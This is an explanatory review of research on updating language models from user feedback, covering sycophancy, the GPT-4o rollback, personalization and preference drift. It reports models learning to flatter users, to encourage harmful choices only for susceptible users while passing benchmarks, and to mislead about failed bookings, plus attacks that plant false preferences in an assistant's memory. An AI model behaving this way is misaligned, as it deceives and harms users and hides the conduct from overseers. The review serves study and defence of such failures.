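The researchers also tested CODuel on 300 simulated users whose preferences were drawn at random, with no clusters or common tastes. Without the gate, its excess regret was 13% higher than when it learned each user's preferences separately. Any limited group of users will contain some patterns by chance, and the prior applied these to new users as if they were real. With the gate, CODuel did about as well as learning each user's preferences separately. The other methods that share information between users have no gate, and their excess regret was 48–207% higher.

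On the three main tutoring rosters, where sharing helped, the gate made little difference. Removing it reduced excess regret by 1.5% on Composite and had no clear effect on the other two. The gate is therefore a safeguard with little downside for a developer who doesn't yet know how much users have in common.

However, the gate opens or closes for all users at once, based on the average over all completed sessions. It could stay open while the prior harms a minority of users, and it would be slow to close if preferences changed. A developer could reduce the first risk by also comparing the two learners' predictions for each group of users.

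### Updating the user's part alone or the shared part too

CODuel leaves the language model unchanged and learns only which style to request. A system can also update parts of the model as feedback arrives. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a learned prefix of about 32,000 numbers for each user. Its system uses another 205 million numbers, shared by all users, to find relevant items in a user's history and help the model use them.

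They trained the system on the older half of each user's history, then supplied the newer half in five batches. After each batch, they tested it on the same unseen requests. One version never updated, a second updated only the prefixes, and a third updated both the prefixes and the shared part. For comparison, they also retrained the whole personalization system from scratch on all the data so far.

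Updating both parts came within about one percentage point of full retraining on both tasks, without reusing any old data. Updating only the prefixes steadily improved academic titles but helped less with film tags, probably because there was less data per user. The average user had 443 past titles but only 56 past film tags, so each batch contained about 44 titles or six tags per user. Six examples are too few to learn much about one person, but six from each of 100 people give the shared part several hundred. The experiment didn't test updating only the shared part, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement on film tags came from that part.

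Cao and colleagues recommend using only the shared part for new users at first, because updating a prefix from one or two examples can be unstable. The shared part can still use any history they have. Without a prefix, it raised accuracy on film tags from 60.7% to 62.7% for people outside the training data. Once a prefix exists, random errors in the feedback do limited harm. Corrupting 30% of the feedback lowered the score for titles from 0.476 to 0.468, where 1 is a perfect match with the user's own wording. The test didn't cover the more systematic errors that real feedback can contain.

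### Where deployed systems send their updates

In the accounts that companies published in 2025 and 2026, live feedback updates models that all users share.

| System | Feedback | Time between updates |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected code suggestions | 1.5–2 hours |
| Cursor Composer | Edits that stay in the code, dissatisfied replies | About 5 hours |
| Airbnb customer support | Judgements by support staff | Weeks |
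| Meta's AI characters | Annotators' comparisons, user behaviour | About 6 weeks on average |
| Meta AI | Heart reactions | Not published |

Tab suggests code as a programmer types and handles over 400 million requests a day, or roughly 25–33 million per update. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

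0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. The training method requires suggestions from the version being updated, which is why Cursor releases new versions so often. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. But a single threshold can't suit everyone, since some programmers find a wrong suggestion more distracting than others do. A personal threshold would add only one number per user.

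Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows how a few users' feedback can change the model for everyone. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, users give a heart to about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages, often at the end of a conversation. Meta trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, giving the prediction a small weight increased hearts by 9.7%, and tripling that weight increased them by 28%. The model's tone also became more bubbly for everyone in the test groups, including people who never send hearts, and too much weight on hearts led it to add endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" (OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025.)

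For its AI characters, Meta relied mainly on comparisons by trained annotators, because signals from users remained noisy even after heavy filtering. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long tests. Airbnb collects feedback from the staff who use its support system. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that collecting this feedback during normal work cut the retraining cycle from months to weeks, and that staff used the system's suggestions 4.5% more often in a pilot.

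None of these accounts describes separate weights for each user. Cursor comes closest: it says it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations or types of work.

### Research on individual updates from conversation

Researchers have used live conversations to adapt a model to individuals, but so far mostly with simulated users. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the fact that a model can usually improve its answer after reading the user's next message. For each token of the original answer, they calculate

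ln(probability after reading the next message / probability before)

and train the model to make tokens with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. Suppose a user asks for only yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The words after "yes" become less probable once the model has read the complaint, so training discourages them.

Training on 14,000 real conversations from many people improved most scores on general benchmarks, although one small model became slightly worse at hard problems. Applying the same update to one simulated user's conversations adapted the model to that user. The method does not separate shared from individual preferences, so the developer determines which the model learns by choosing whose conversations to include.

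*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to personal agents, which carry out tasks for a user. A separate model reads each of the user's replies and scores the agent's last action as good, bad or neither. If the reply contains a correction, the model also writes a short hint, which the system uses to train the agent on how it should have acted. The system updates the agent's weights while the agent stays in service. The agent adapted to simulated users in about ten sessions. These updates are individual only if each user has their own copy of the weights, because people who share a copy also share its updates.

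*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) adds an explicit list of hypotheses about the user. The system revises this list as conversations accumulate and uses it to guide training. Keeping the hypotheses separate from the weights makes it easier to see what the system has inferred about a particular user.

If a company combined fast individual updates with frequent shared ones, a user's saved weights or prefix might no longer fit after the shared model changed. CODuel avoids this by storing every choice and recalculating its estimates whenever it corrects the shared scores. This takes little computation for seven numbers per student, but much more for prefixes. In one of Cao and colleagues' measurements, updating a prefix from ten past items took about two seconds. Doing this for a million users, one after another, would take 24 days, while Cursor releases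 a new version of Composer every few hours. It would be more practical to refit each user's part only when that user returns.

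## Deciding which feedback may change the model for everyone

Companies mostly use live feedback to update a model that all users share, so they have to decide which preferences that model should adopt. Statistics can show how many people want something, but not whether the model should provide it, because many people can like something that isn't good for them. The best-documented example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't.

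*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a live experiment reported in an earlier preprint (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more candid one. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A system that averaged such ratings over thousands of people would correctly find a shared preference for the flattering chatbot.

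Agreement isn't always flattery, though, since users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared the chosen and rejected responses in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The gap was often largest where the user was right, but when users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment participants slightly favoured disagreement.

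Training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that light training makes a model endorse false beliefs more often if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrections. Suppose raters choose agreement over correction 55% of the time, which gives agreement a lead of 0.2 in Bradley–Terry scores, and the original model agrees with mistaken users 40% of the time. With the penalty strength β at 0.1, as in the router example, the trained model agrees with them 83% of the time. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough from the reward for agreement to stop it from becoming more common, which would be 0.2 here. But the developer needs a way to recognise when a user is mistaken, or the subtraction will also discourage agreement with users who are right.

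### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. It started withdrawing the update four days later because the model had begun to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory, and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the clicks had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

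OpenAI tested the update before release, but had no specific test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test (a live comparison of two versions) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because, much like the new reward, it measured whether users liked an answer at the time.

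OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good.

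The episode is good evidence that momentary approval, even from many users, isn't enough to justify changing the model for everyone. It is weaker evidence against using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data at all. OpenAI didn't report a comparison with this data removed, and it described the data as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with answers that users come to regret, but it may not prevent flattery. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the flattering chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that Meta chose heart reactions as a training signal partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to stay. A developer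 that measures long-term satisfaction by whether users return could therefore still reward flattery.

### How some users' wish for approval affects everyone

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in simulations that feedback from a few users can teach a model harmful behaviour. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by a language model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement to give in to the temptation.

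When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and still gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell the two groups apart because the prompt included background on each user, with hints that some were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The result held with different hints.

Average scores hid this behaviour for two reasons. First, if harmful answers rise from 0% to 90% for 2% of users, the overall rate rises by only 1.8 percentage points. Second, benchmark questions don't include the personal details that triggered the behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

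Williams and colleagues tried to fix the problem, with mixed results. Adding safety examples hardly reduced the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It did improve benchmark scores, which made the model seem safer than it was. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a booking task, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead tried to talk users out of booking.

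Real users rarely say that they want validation, so Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when the model's input doesn't show who wants it. They trained a small model on simulated users' emotional reactions and varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, half of which had writers whom other Reddit users had judged to be at fault.

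Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault writers that they weren't in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this rate unchanged, but each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of users who were validation-seekers raised it by 3–4 points. The model could still distinguish at-fault writers from blameless ones, but it endorsed both more often. Asking to be told if they were wrong gave at-fault writers little protection. In the runs where about a quarter or half of users were validation-seekers, endorsement rose by 11 points for those who asked and by 13 points for those who made no request.

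When the model could see users' goals during training, it behaved more like Williams and colleagues' model. It endorsed validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users. Separating users' preferences therefore largely stopped flattery from spreading to other users, but made it worse for those who wanted it.

Standard benchmarks again missed the change. Zhang and colleagues detected it by scoring at-fault and blameless writers separately and by including requests for honesty. Both studies used simulated users and small models, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a real product.

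### Finding out what feedback rewards

A developer can look for undesirable preferences in the data before training on it. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding them without guessing in advance what they might be.

The method first converts the two responses in each pair to embeddings and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes data using a few features at a time, then learns 32 ways in which responses commonly differ, about four of which apply to a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model checks the description against 300 other pairs. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length. These features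 provided about two thirds of a full reward model's advantage over guessing.

In data from LMArena (a later name for Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the strongest examples of refusal, the model had correctly refused toxic requests, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe alternative. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points. A preference that seems shared can therefore depend on whom the developer asks and in what setting.

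Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest, then trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, with no measurable loss on tests of other abilities. The gain was large for a small change, but the model still failed more than half of the safety test. These voters apparently did prefer the unsafe answers, so reversing their votes was a policy decision rather than a correction of noise.

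A developer may need to interpret some results before acting on them. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to be chosen, even though three quarters of participants placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that people disliked the topic only because it was irrelevant to their questions. A reward model trained on these choices might also penalize sustainability in answers where it is relevant.

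### Letting feedback change only the user's own settings

The most cautious rule is to let a person's feedback change only how the model treats that person. A mistaken inference then affects one user, who can notice and correct it. The rule suits preferences about length, format and tone. But each user has to report a fault that affects everyone separately, and new users will still encounter it.

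Individual settings can also increase flattery. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the user's message, the rate of inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points, without any training on that user's feedback. Williams and colleagues warn that a user's feedback could train a model to behave harmfully only with that user, which a general test would probably miss.

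A developer can reduce these risks by personalizing only a few chosen features. Movva and colleagues looked for the features on which Community Alignment participants differed most. The clearest difference was over whether a response used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most participants preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The researchers fitted a shared model to the less active half of participants, then adjusted only the weight on this feature for each participant in the more active half.

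After 16 conversations per person, personalizing a single named feature improved predictions of unseen choices by 1.1% on a standard measure of ranking accuracy. The gain is small, but Eldagla and colleagues had found no reliable benefit on the same dataset when they personalized many directions at once. The developer also knows that personalizing only this feature won't affect a user's politics or whether the model corrects their mistakes.

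### Requiring support from many independent users

If only individual settings could change, the shared model would never improve, so a developer also needs a rule for shared changes. The developer could require support from many independent users, or from groups that usually disagree, as Community Notes does. This keeps out individual quirks and the tastes of a single group, but not flattery, which many kinds of people may enjoy. It also delays genuine changes.

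Support for a change should depend on how many people favor it rather than how many ratings they give. Suppose ten users give 100 ratings each and 990 users give one each. If every rating counts equally, the ten heavy users supply about half the total. With the variances used earlier, the most accurate estimate gives each heavy user only 4.8 times the weight of someone with one rating, so the ten together have less than 5% of the total weight.

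Weighting by person fails if one person controls many accounts or if a group agrees to vote together. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that feedback from a single ordinary user can change a model for everyone, so a developer can't rely on other people's feedback to dilute it. It is safer to treat volunteered feedback as a suggested change and test it on randomly selected users, much as X does with notes.

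### Fixing some behaviour by policy

Some behaviour shouldn't change, no matter how many users want it to. Meta encountered this problem when it trained a model to predict whether users would react to a response with a heart. Users rarely give refusals a heart, so the model sometimes penalized correct refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, and Meta relied on a separate safety reward instead.

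Meta's most aggressive version gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3 and hearts 0.3. The helpfulness score still fell by 16%, and the safety score fell too. When a developer combines rewards this way, a gain in popularity can make up for a loss in safety. A fixed limit is stricter, because the system rejects any answer that fails the safety check, however much users would like it.

The main objection to fixing behaviour by policy is that the developer may be wrong, and users can't correct the mistake through their feedback. Written principles also have little effect unless the developer tests whether the model follows them. For example, OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update.

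Well-meant principles can encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values such as supportiveness and empathy because they were likely to favour sycophancy, then trained a small model using automated graders instructed either to emphasize or to suppress those values. Emphasizing them produced 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them.

The three rules work best together. If a user complains that an answer about descaling a kettle is too long, the system can shorten that user's answers immediately, and shorten everyone's only if a random sample of users agree. If a user gives the model a thumbs-down for correcting a dangerous mistake about mixing cleaning products, the complaint shouldn't make the model less willing to correct anyone, including that user. Policy should cover only behaviour that the developer can define and test, such as correcting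 dangerous mistakes, and leave matters of taste to users.

### Distinguishing a changed preference from a planted memory

Individual settings need protection too, because a statement about what a user wants may not come from that user. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has learned its user likes detailed technical explanations. Weeks later, it reads that the user now wants short summaries without code. The user may have become a manager, want brevity only in certain meetings, or be joking. Somebody else may also have planted the sentence in a document the assistant retrieved.

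Two simple clues are where the statement came from and how long ago the user last confirmed the old preference. Hossain and colleagues prove that any rule using only these clues faces a tradeoff:

share of planted changes accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ measures how well the clues distinguish genuine changes from the best imitation an attacker can produce. It ranges from 0, when the two look identical, to 1, when they never look alike. If δ is 0.6, a rule that accepts only 10% of planted changes must reject at least 30% of genuine ones. Using the user's whole history can reduce these errors. Asking the user can too, but it is worth doing only if the interruption is less harmful than the mistakes it prevents.

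The CAPTURE system keeps lasting preferences separate from those that apply to one project or one session. When a new statement arrives, the system can keep the old preference, add a new one, restrict the old one to a particular context, replace it, quarantine the statement, or ask the user. It stores a quarantined statement without acting on it, and deletes it after about two weeks if nothing confirms it. It asks at most about one question every 12 interactions.

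Hossain and colleagues tested the system on 480 simulated histories.

| Method | Planted changes that affected answers | The same, when attackers adapted to the method | Genuine changes followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour recent statements | 51.6% | Not tested | 85.7% |
| Accept changes only from the user's own messages | 20.0% | 22.1% | 74.1% |
| Simpler model trained on the same examples | 15.9% | 27.9% | 82.1% |
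| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 24.7% | 83.5% |

CAPTURE followed genuine changes almost as often as the method that favours recent statements, and was much harder to manipulate. Most of its advantage came from training on labelled examples, since the simpler model did nearly as well. A filter that accepts only the user's own messages failed most often when users pasted in text that an attacker had written. The filter let through 43.6% of these planted changes, compared with 17.5% for CAPTURE. But when attackers adapted to each method, CAPTURE was no more secure than the filter.

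CAPTURE also has a safety limit that nothing in memory can alter. Without this limit, the system followed genuine changes 4 percentage points more often, but attempts to obtain unsafe answers succeeded three times as often.

The system protects one user's memory, and Hossain and colleagues didn't test it on a shared model. Quarantining changes and asking users about them could still be useful for a shared model. A developer could hold back a suspicious change until independent users confirm it, or ask a random sample of users directly.

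### Whether gates protect the majority's status quo

All these rules favour the model's current behaviour. That behaviour reflects earlier raters and the developer's choices and never had to pass the same tests, but any change to it needs broad support. Suppose 10% of users come from a culture where the model's usual tone seems rude. They may complain consistently for years without becoming a majority. If the rule requires agreement between groups, a larger group that likes the current tone can also block the change.

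Individual settings partly solve this problem, because they let a minority get what it wants without anyone else's agreement. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users, and planned to let them choose between several personalities. But settings don't help people who leave because of the default before they find the settings, and they can't change behaviour that the developer has fixed by policy. OpenAI also said it was exploring ways to include broader, democratic feedback in its defaults.

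Removing the gates wouldn't necessarily help minorities, because the shared model would then follow whoever gave the most feedback or rewarded it most strongly. A gate could have protected some users in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. About a quarter of users wanted validation, and training on everyone's reactions made the model less candid even with people who asked for honesty.

A fairer approach is to require the default to pass the same test as any proposed replacement. The developer can regularly show both versions to random samples of users without saying which is current, and include enough people from small groups to measure their preferences separately. If neither version has broad support, the developer can ask new users to choose instead of automatically keeping the old default. For behaviour fixed by policy, the developer can publish its reasons and a review date, so that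 users who disagree can challenge the rule by means other than clicking thumbs-down.

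## Recognising and following a real change in shared preferences

A system that protects its shared model from unusual users and passing enthusiasms still has to detect when people in general start to want something different. The weighting rule in the earlier examples treats the shared preference as fixed, so each new rating moves the estimate less than the one before. If the preference can change, recent feedback should count more than old feedback, and the developer has to decide how much more.

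### The gain for a slowly moving value

Economists first met this problem when forecasting income. In the 1950s, Milton Friedman suggested that people judge their normal income from a weighted average of past incomes, with weights that shrink by a constant fraction for each period further back. According to Luo and Young (2014), in *Signal Extraction and Rational Inattention*, John Muth showed in 1960 that such an average gives the estimate with the smallest average squared error if the true value follows a random walk (changing by an independent random step each period) and each observation adds independent noise. Lang (1987), in *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts*, points out that Muth's result is a special case of one that Wold had derived in 1938.

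A system can calculate this average without storing any old ratings:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (today's average rating − old estimate)

The gain is the fraction of each prediction error by which the estimate moves. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving quantities, finds it as follows. Let P be the variance of the developer's uncertainty about the shared preference just before today's ratings arrive, and R the variance of the noise in today's average. Then

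gain = P / (P + R)

which is the same weighting rule as before. Today's ratings reduce the uncertainty by gain × P. Overnight, the preference may drift, which adds the drift variance, Q. The gain settles at the level where the ratings remove exactly as much uncertainty as the drift adds, so gain × P = Q. Solving the two equations gives a version of Muth's formula:

gain = √(ρ + ρ²/4) − ρ/2, where ρ = Q / R

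Suppose 100 new users a day each rate one short answer. A single rating differs from the shared preference with a variance of 1.25 (0.25 for individual taste and 1 for noise), so the daily average has a variance of 0.0125. If the developer sets the daily drift variance at 0.0001, ρ is 0.008 and the gain, which is the weight on today's ratings, is 8.6%. Yesterday's ratings get 7.8% of the weight, and those from 30 days ago get 0.6%.

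| Drift variance the developer assumes | Typical drift this implies over a year | Gain | Time to absorb half of a sudden shift | Typical error if the true drift variance is 0.0001 | Typical error if it is 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.19 stars | 8.6% | About 8 days | 0.033 stars | 0.024 stars |
| 0.000001 | 0.019 stars | 0.9% | About 77 days | 0.075 stars | 0.011 stars |

Assuming a drift variance that is too low or too high more than doubles the typical error, but a value that is too low adds 0.042 stars, while one that is too high adds only 0.013.

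### Why past stability makes a system slow

A developer who assumes no drift ends up estimating shared preferences with a plain average of every rating so far. If feedback arrives at a steady rate and preferences shift suddenly after two years, the average takes another two years to move halfway to the new value.

Estimating the drift from past data is better, but small drifts are hard to detect. The difference between two daily averages taken *k* days apart has a variance of 2R + kQ. For consecutive days, the variance is 0.0251 with the higher drift in the table and 0.025001 with the lower one, and no realistic amount of data would distinguish them. For days 100 apart, the variances are 0.0350 and 0.0251, a difference that a developer could detect with several years of data. If preferences hardly moved in those years, the developer will correctly choose a low gain, but the system will then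 be slow to adapt if people later start reading answers on their phones and want them shorter.

One solution is to keep the low gain and watch for errors that keep pointing the same way. Suppose the shared preference suddenly rises by 0.2 stars in a system with a gain of 0.9%. After ten days, the estimate has absorbed less than a tenth of the shift, and new ratings have been 0.19 stars above the predictions on average. Chance errors in a ten-day average are typically about 0.036 stars, so this one is more than five times the usual size. The system could then switch to the higher drift variance until its errors shrink again. (If it checks for such runs every day, it needs a strict threshold, or it will raise frequent false alarms.)

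This alarm only shows that the ratings have changed. Before updating the model's answers for everyone, the developer has to find out whether people's preferences have changed too.

### Finding out who has changed

The best evidence comes from people who gave feedback both before and after the suspected change. Suppose a returning user rated ten short answers before and ten after, each with a noise variance of 1. The difference between the two averages has a variance of 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2, so noise alone typically produces a difference of about 0.45 stars. A real shift of 0.2 stars is less than half that size, so it can't be detected from one user's ratings. When the change is averaged across 1,000 returning users, the noise falls to 0.014 stars, and the same shift is about 14 times as large. Lasting differences between users don't add to the noise because each user's later ratings are compared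 with their own earlier ones.

The spread of these changes shows individual drift. If their variance is 0.25 instead of 0.2, the extra 0.05 probably comes from users whose tastes have moved in different directions. The spread can also show that only some users share a change. If a fifth of users moved by one star and the rest didn't move, the average change would still be 0.2 stars, but the variance would be 0.36. The developer should then look for what that fifth have in common before changing everyone's answers.

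Newcomers have no earlier ratings, so the developer must analyse them separately. Suppose existing users still give short answers 3.6 stars on average, but newcomers, who give them 4.4, now make up a quarter of all users. The overall average rises to 3.8, although nobody has changed their mind. The developer may still want a new default because the population is different, but has no reason to change what existing users get. The average can also rise because people who dislike short answers stop using the product.

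People's preferences may also change as they get used to the product. Someone who has used a chatbot for months may need less explanation than a beginner. All returning users might then shift in the same direction, while today's newcomers want the same as last year's newcomers did.

| What happened | Average change in returning users | Spread of their changes | Newcomers compared with earlier newcomers |
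|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference rose by 0.2 | +0.2 | Noise only | +0.2 |
| Individuals drifted in different directions | 0 | More than noise | No change |
| Different people joined | 0 | Noise only | Different |
| People got used to the product | +0.2 | Noise only | No change |

These comparisons assume that the answers haven't changed. If the developer released a better model between the two periods, ratings will rise even if people want the same things as before. Showing some of the old answers again would separate changes in preferences from changes in the answers.

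### The 2004 jump in Netflix ratings

The rise in Netflix's average rating in early 2004, from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6, shows how hard it can be to explain a change afterwards. Koren considered three explanations:

- Netflix had started matching people with films that suited them better. Its recommendations drove 60% of rentals, so an improvement could have had a large effect on what people watched and rated.
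- People had started giving higher ratings in general, perhaps because Netflix had changed the labels on the stars. Five stars might once have meant "superb movie" and later "loved it", which is easier to satisfy.
- Newer customers were less demanding. Most people in the data gave their first rating in 2004 or later.

Koren rejected the explanation about newer customers because ratings also rose sharply among people who had been rating films before 2003.

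Koren tested the other two explanations by fitting a model to all the ratings and splitting its predictions into two parts, the general offsets for films and viewers and a measure of how well each film suited the person rating it. The match between people and films improved steadily from early 2004, as the first explanation predicts. The general offsets made a single, smaller jump at the same time, which fits a change in the labels or something similar. Koren couldn't establish the cause of that jump without more information about what Netflix did.

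The evidence supports two explanations, neither of which requires a change in what people wanted from a film. A running estimate based on the average rating would have included the whole rise as if it were a new shared preference. A record of every change to the labels, layout and recommendations would have made the rise much easier to explain.

Koren's model separates these effects by letting different parts change at different speeds. Each film has a separate offset for each of 30 periods of about ten weeks, because a film's popularity changes slowly and most films have plenty of ratings. Viewers have far fewer ratings each, so one number describes how a viewer's severity gradually changes:

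offset on a given day = usual offset + drift rate × (days since the viewer's average rating date)^0.4

For earlier dates, the second term is negative. The model then adds the adjustment for each user on each day. Koren sets this adjustment to zero when predicting future days because a viewer's future mood is unknown, so the adjustment helps only by keeping past moods out of the other estimates.

Letting film offsets change reduced the typical error only from 0.980 to 0.977 stars, and adding gradual drift in viewers' offsets reduced it to 0.973. Tastes in films also changed, and a model with 20 taste factors that could change over time was slightly more accurate than one with 200 fixed factors (0.889 stars against 0.891).

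Koren also found that predictions were most accurate when old ratings kept their full weight, even though people's tastes and rating habits changed. This doesn't contradict Muth's result, which is about a single moving value. A ten-year-old rating may be a poor guide to how harshly a viewer rates today, but it still helps to show which films appeal to the same people. Discarding it loses both kinds of information. It is better to give each part of the model that changes its own drift and to use all the data to estimate the rest.

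### PEARL and selective forgetting

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) applies a similar idea to a system that learns while it serves users. In the paper's example, a user who used to want concise answers now prefers detailed ones, but still cares just as much about factual accuracy. A system that discounts all old feedback has to relearn the preference for accuracy. PEARL is designed to become less certain only about the preferences it has started to get wrong.

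PEARL is a small network that chooses between responses already written by several language models. It describes each combination of user and response with 128 numbers and keeps track of how much evidence it has in each direction of that space. For each response, it adds a bonus to the predicted rating:

score = predicted rating + 4 × user's recent error × uncertainty about the response

PEARL shows the response with the highest score. In an ordinary system of this kind, every rating reduces the uncertainty in one direction, and nothing increases it again. PEARL also reduces the uncertainty, but if the prediction error was larger than that user's recent average, it adds some back in the same direction. The amount added is proportional to the squared error, and the uncertainty can never exceed its starting level.

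The recent error is a running average that gives the newest error a weight of 70%. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and a user's recent error is 0.1. If PEARL predicts a rating of 0.8 and the user gives 0.3, the recent error rises to 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.38. The bonus for uncertain responses nearly quadruples, so PEARL will try more alternatives with this user. As its predictions improve, it goes back to choosing the response with the highest predicted rating.

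Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on PRISM, using the 5,011 exchanges in which one person had given four responses clearly different scores. They trained the network on half of each person's data, then reversed the ratings of a random share of users, so that their favourite response became their lowest-rated. The table shows the average rating of the chosen responses after ten passes through the data.

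| Method | No users reversed | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.681 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.667 |
| PEARL without adding uncertainty back | – | 0.649 | 0.616 | 0.640 |
| Always choose the highest predicted rating | 0.684 | 0.631 | 0.601 | 0.621 |
| No updates after training | 0.664 | 0.604 | 0.541 | 0.480 |
| Random choice | 0.554 | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.537 |

Updating at all made the largest difference. When 75% of users had reversed their preferences, a system that never updated did worse than choosing at random. Selective forgetting added 2.5 points (on a scale of 100) when half of users had reversed, and did almost no harm when nobody had. Systems that kept only the 200 to 1,000 most recent interactions scored 0.544 to 0.560, hardly better than random. With 1,500 users, even 1,000 interactions average less than one per user, which may explain the low scores.

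The advantage took time to appear, though. After a single pass through the data, PEARL was 1.3 points behind the method that always chooses the highest predicted rating when 25% of users had reversed. It was 0.4 points ahead when 50% had, a difference that could be chance, and clearly ahead, by 4.7 points, only when 75% had. The later passes replayed the same exchanges, only about three per user on average. A live chatbot gets new questions, so the first pass may be a better guide to how PEARL would perform in practice.

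In a test where 75% of users changed gradually, PEARL finished 3.6 points ahead of always choosing the highest predicted rating. But the version of PEARL that didn't add uncertainty back finished only 0.2 points behind the full method, so nearly all of the benefit came from exploring more with users whose ratings were hard to predict. The reversals were also a strange test of selective forgetting, since they changed everything an affected user liked. Reversing only one preference, such as a preference for detail, would test the central claim more directly.

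The experiment mainly tests how a system follows individual change. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy picked the affected users at random, gave them no new shared preference, and measured how well the system served each person. When half of users reverse their preferences, the shared preference largely cancels out. When 75% reverse, the average changes direction, but the experiment didn't check whether the system could recognise this as a shared change and apply it to people who hadn't yet given feedback. A developer could adapt the method by tracking prediction errors for each quality across many users, and raising the gain for a quality such as brevity only when independent users' ratings all differ from the predictions in the same direction.

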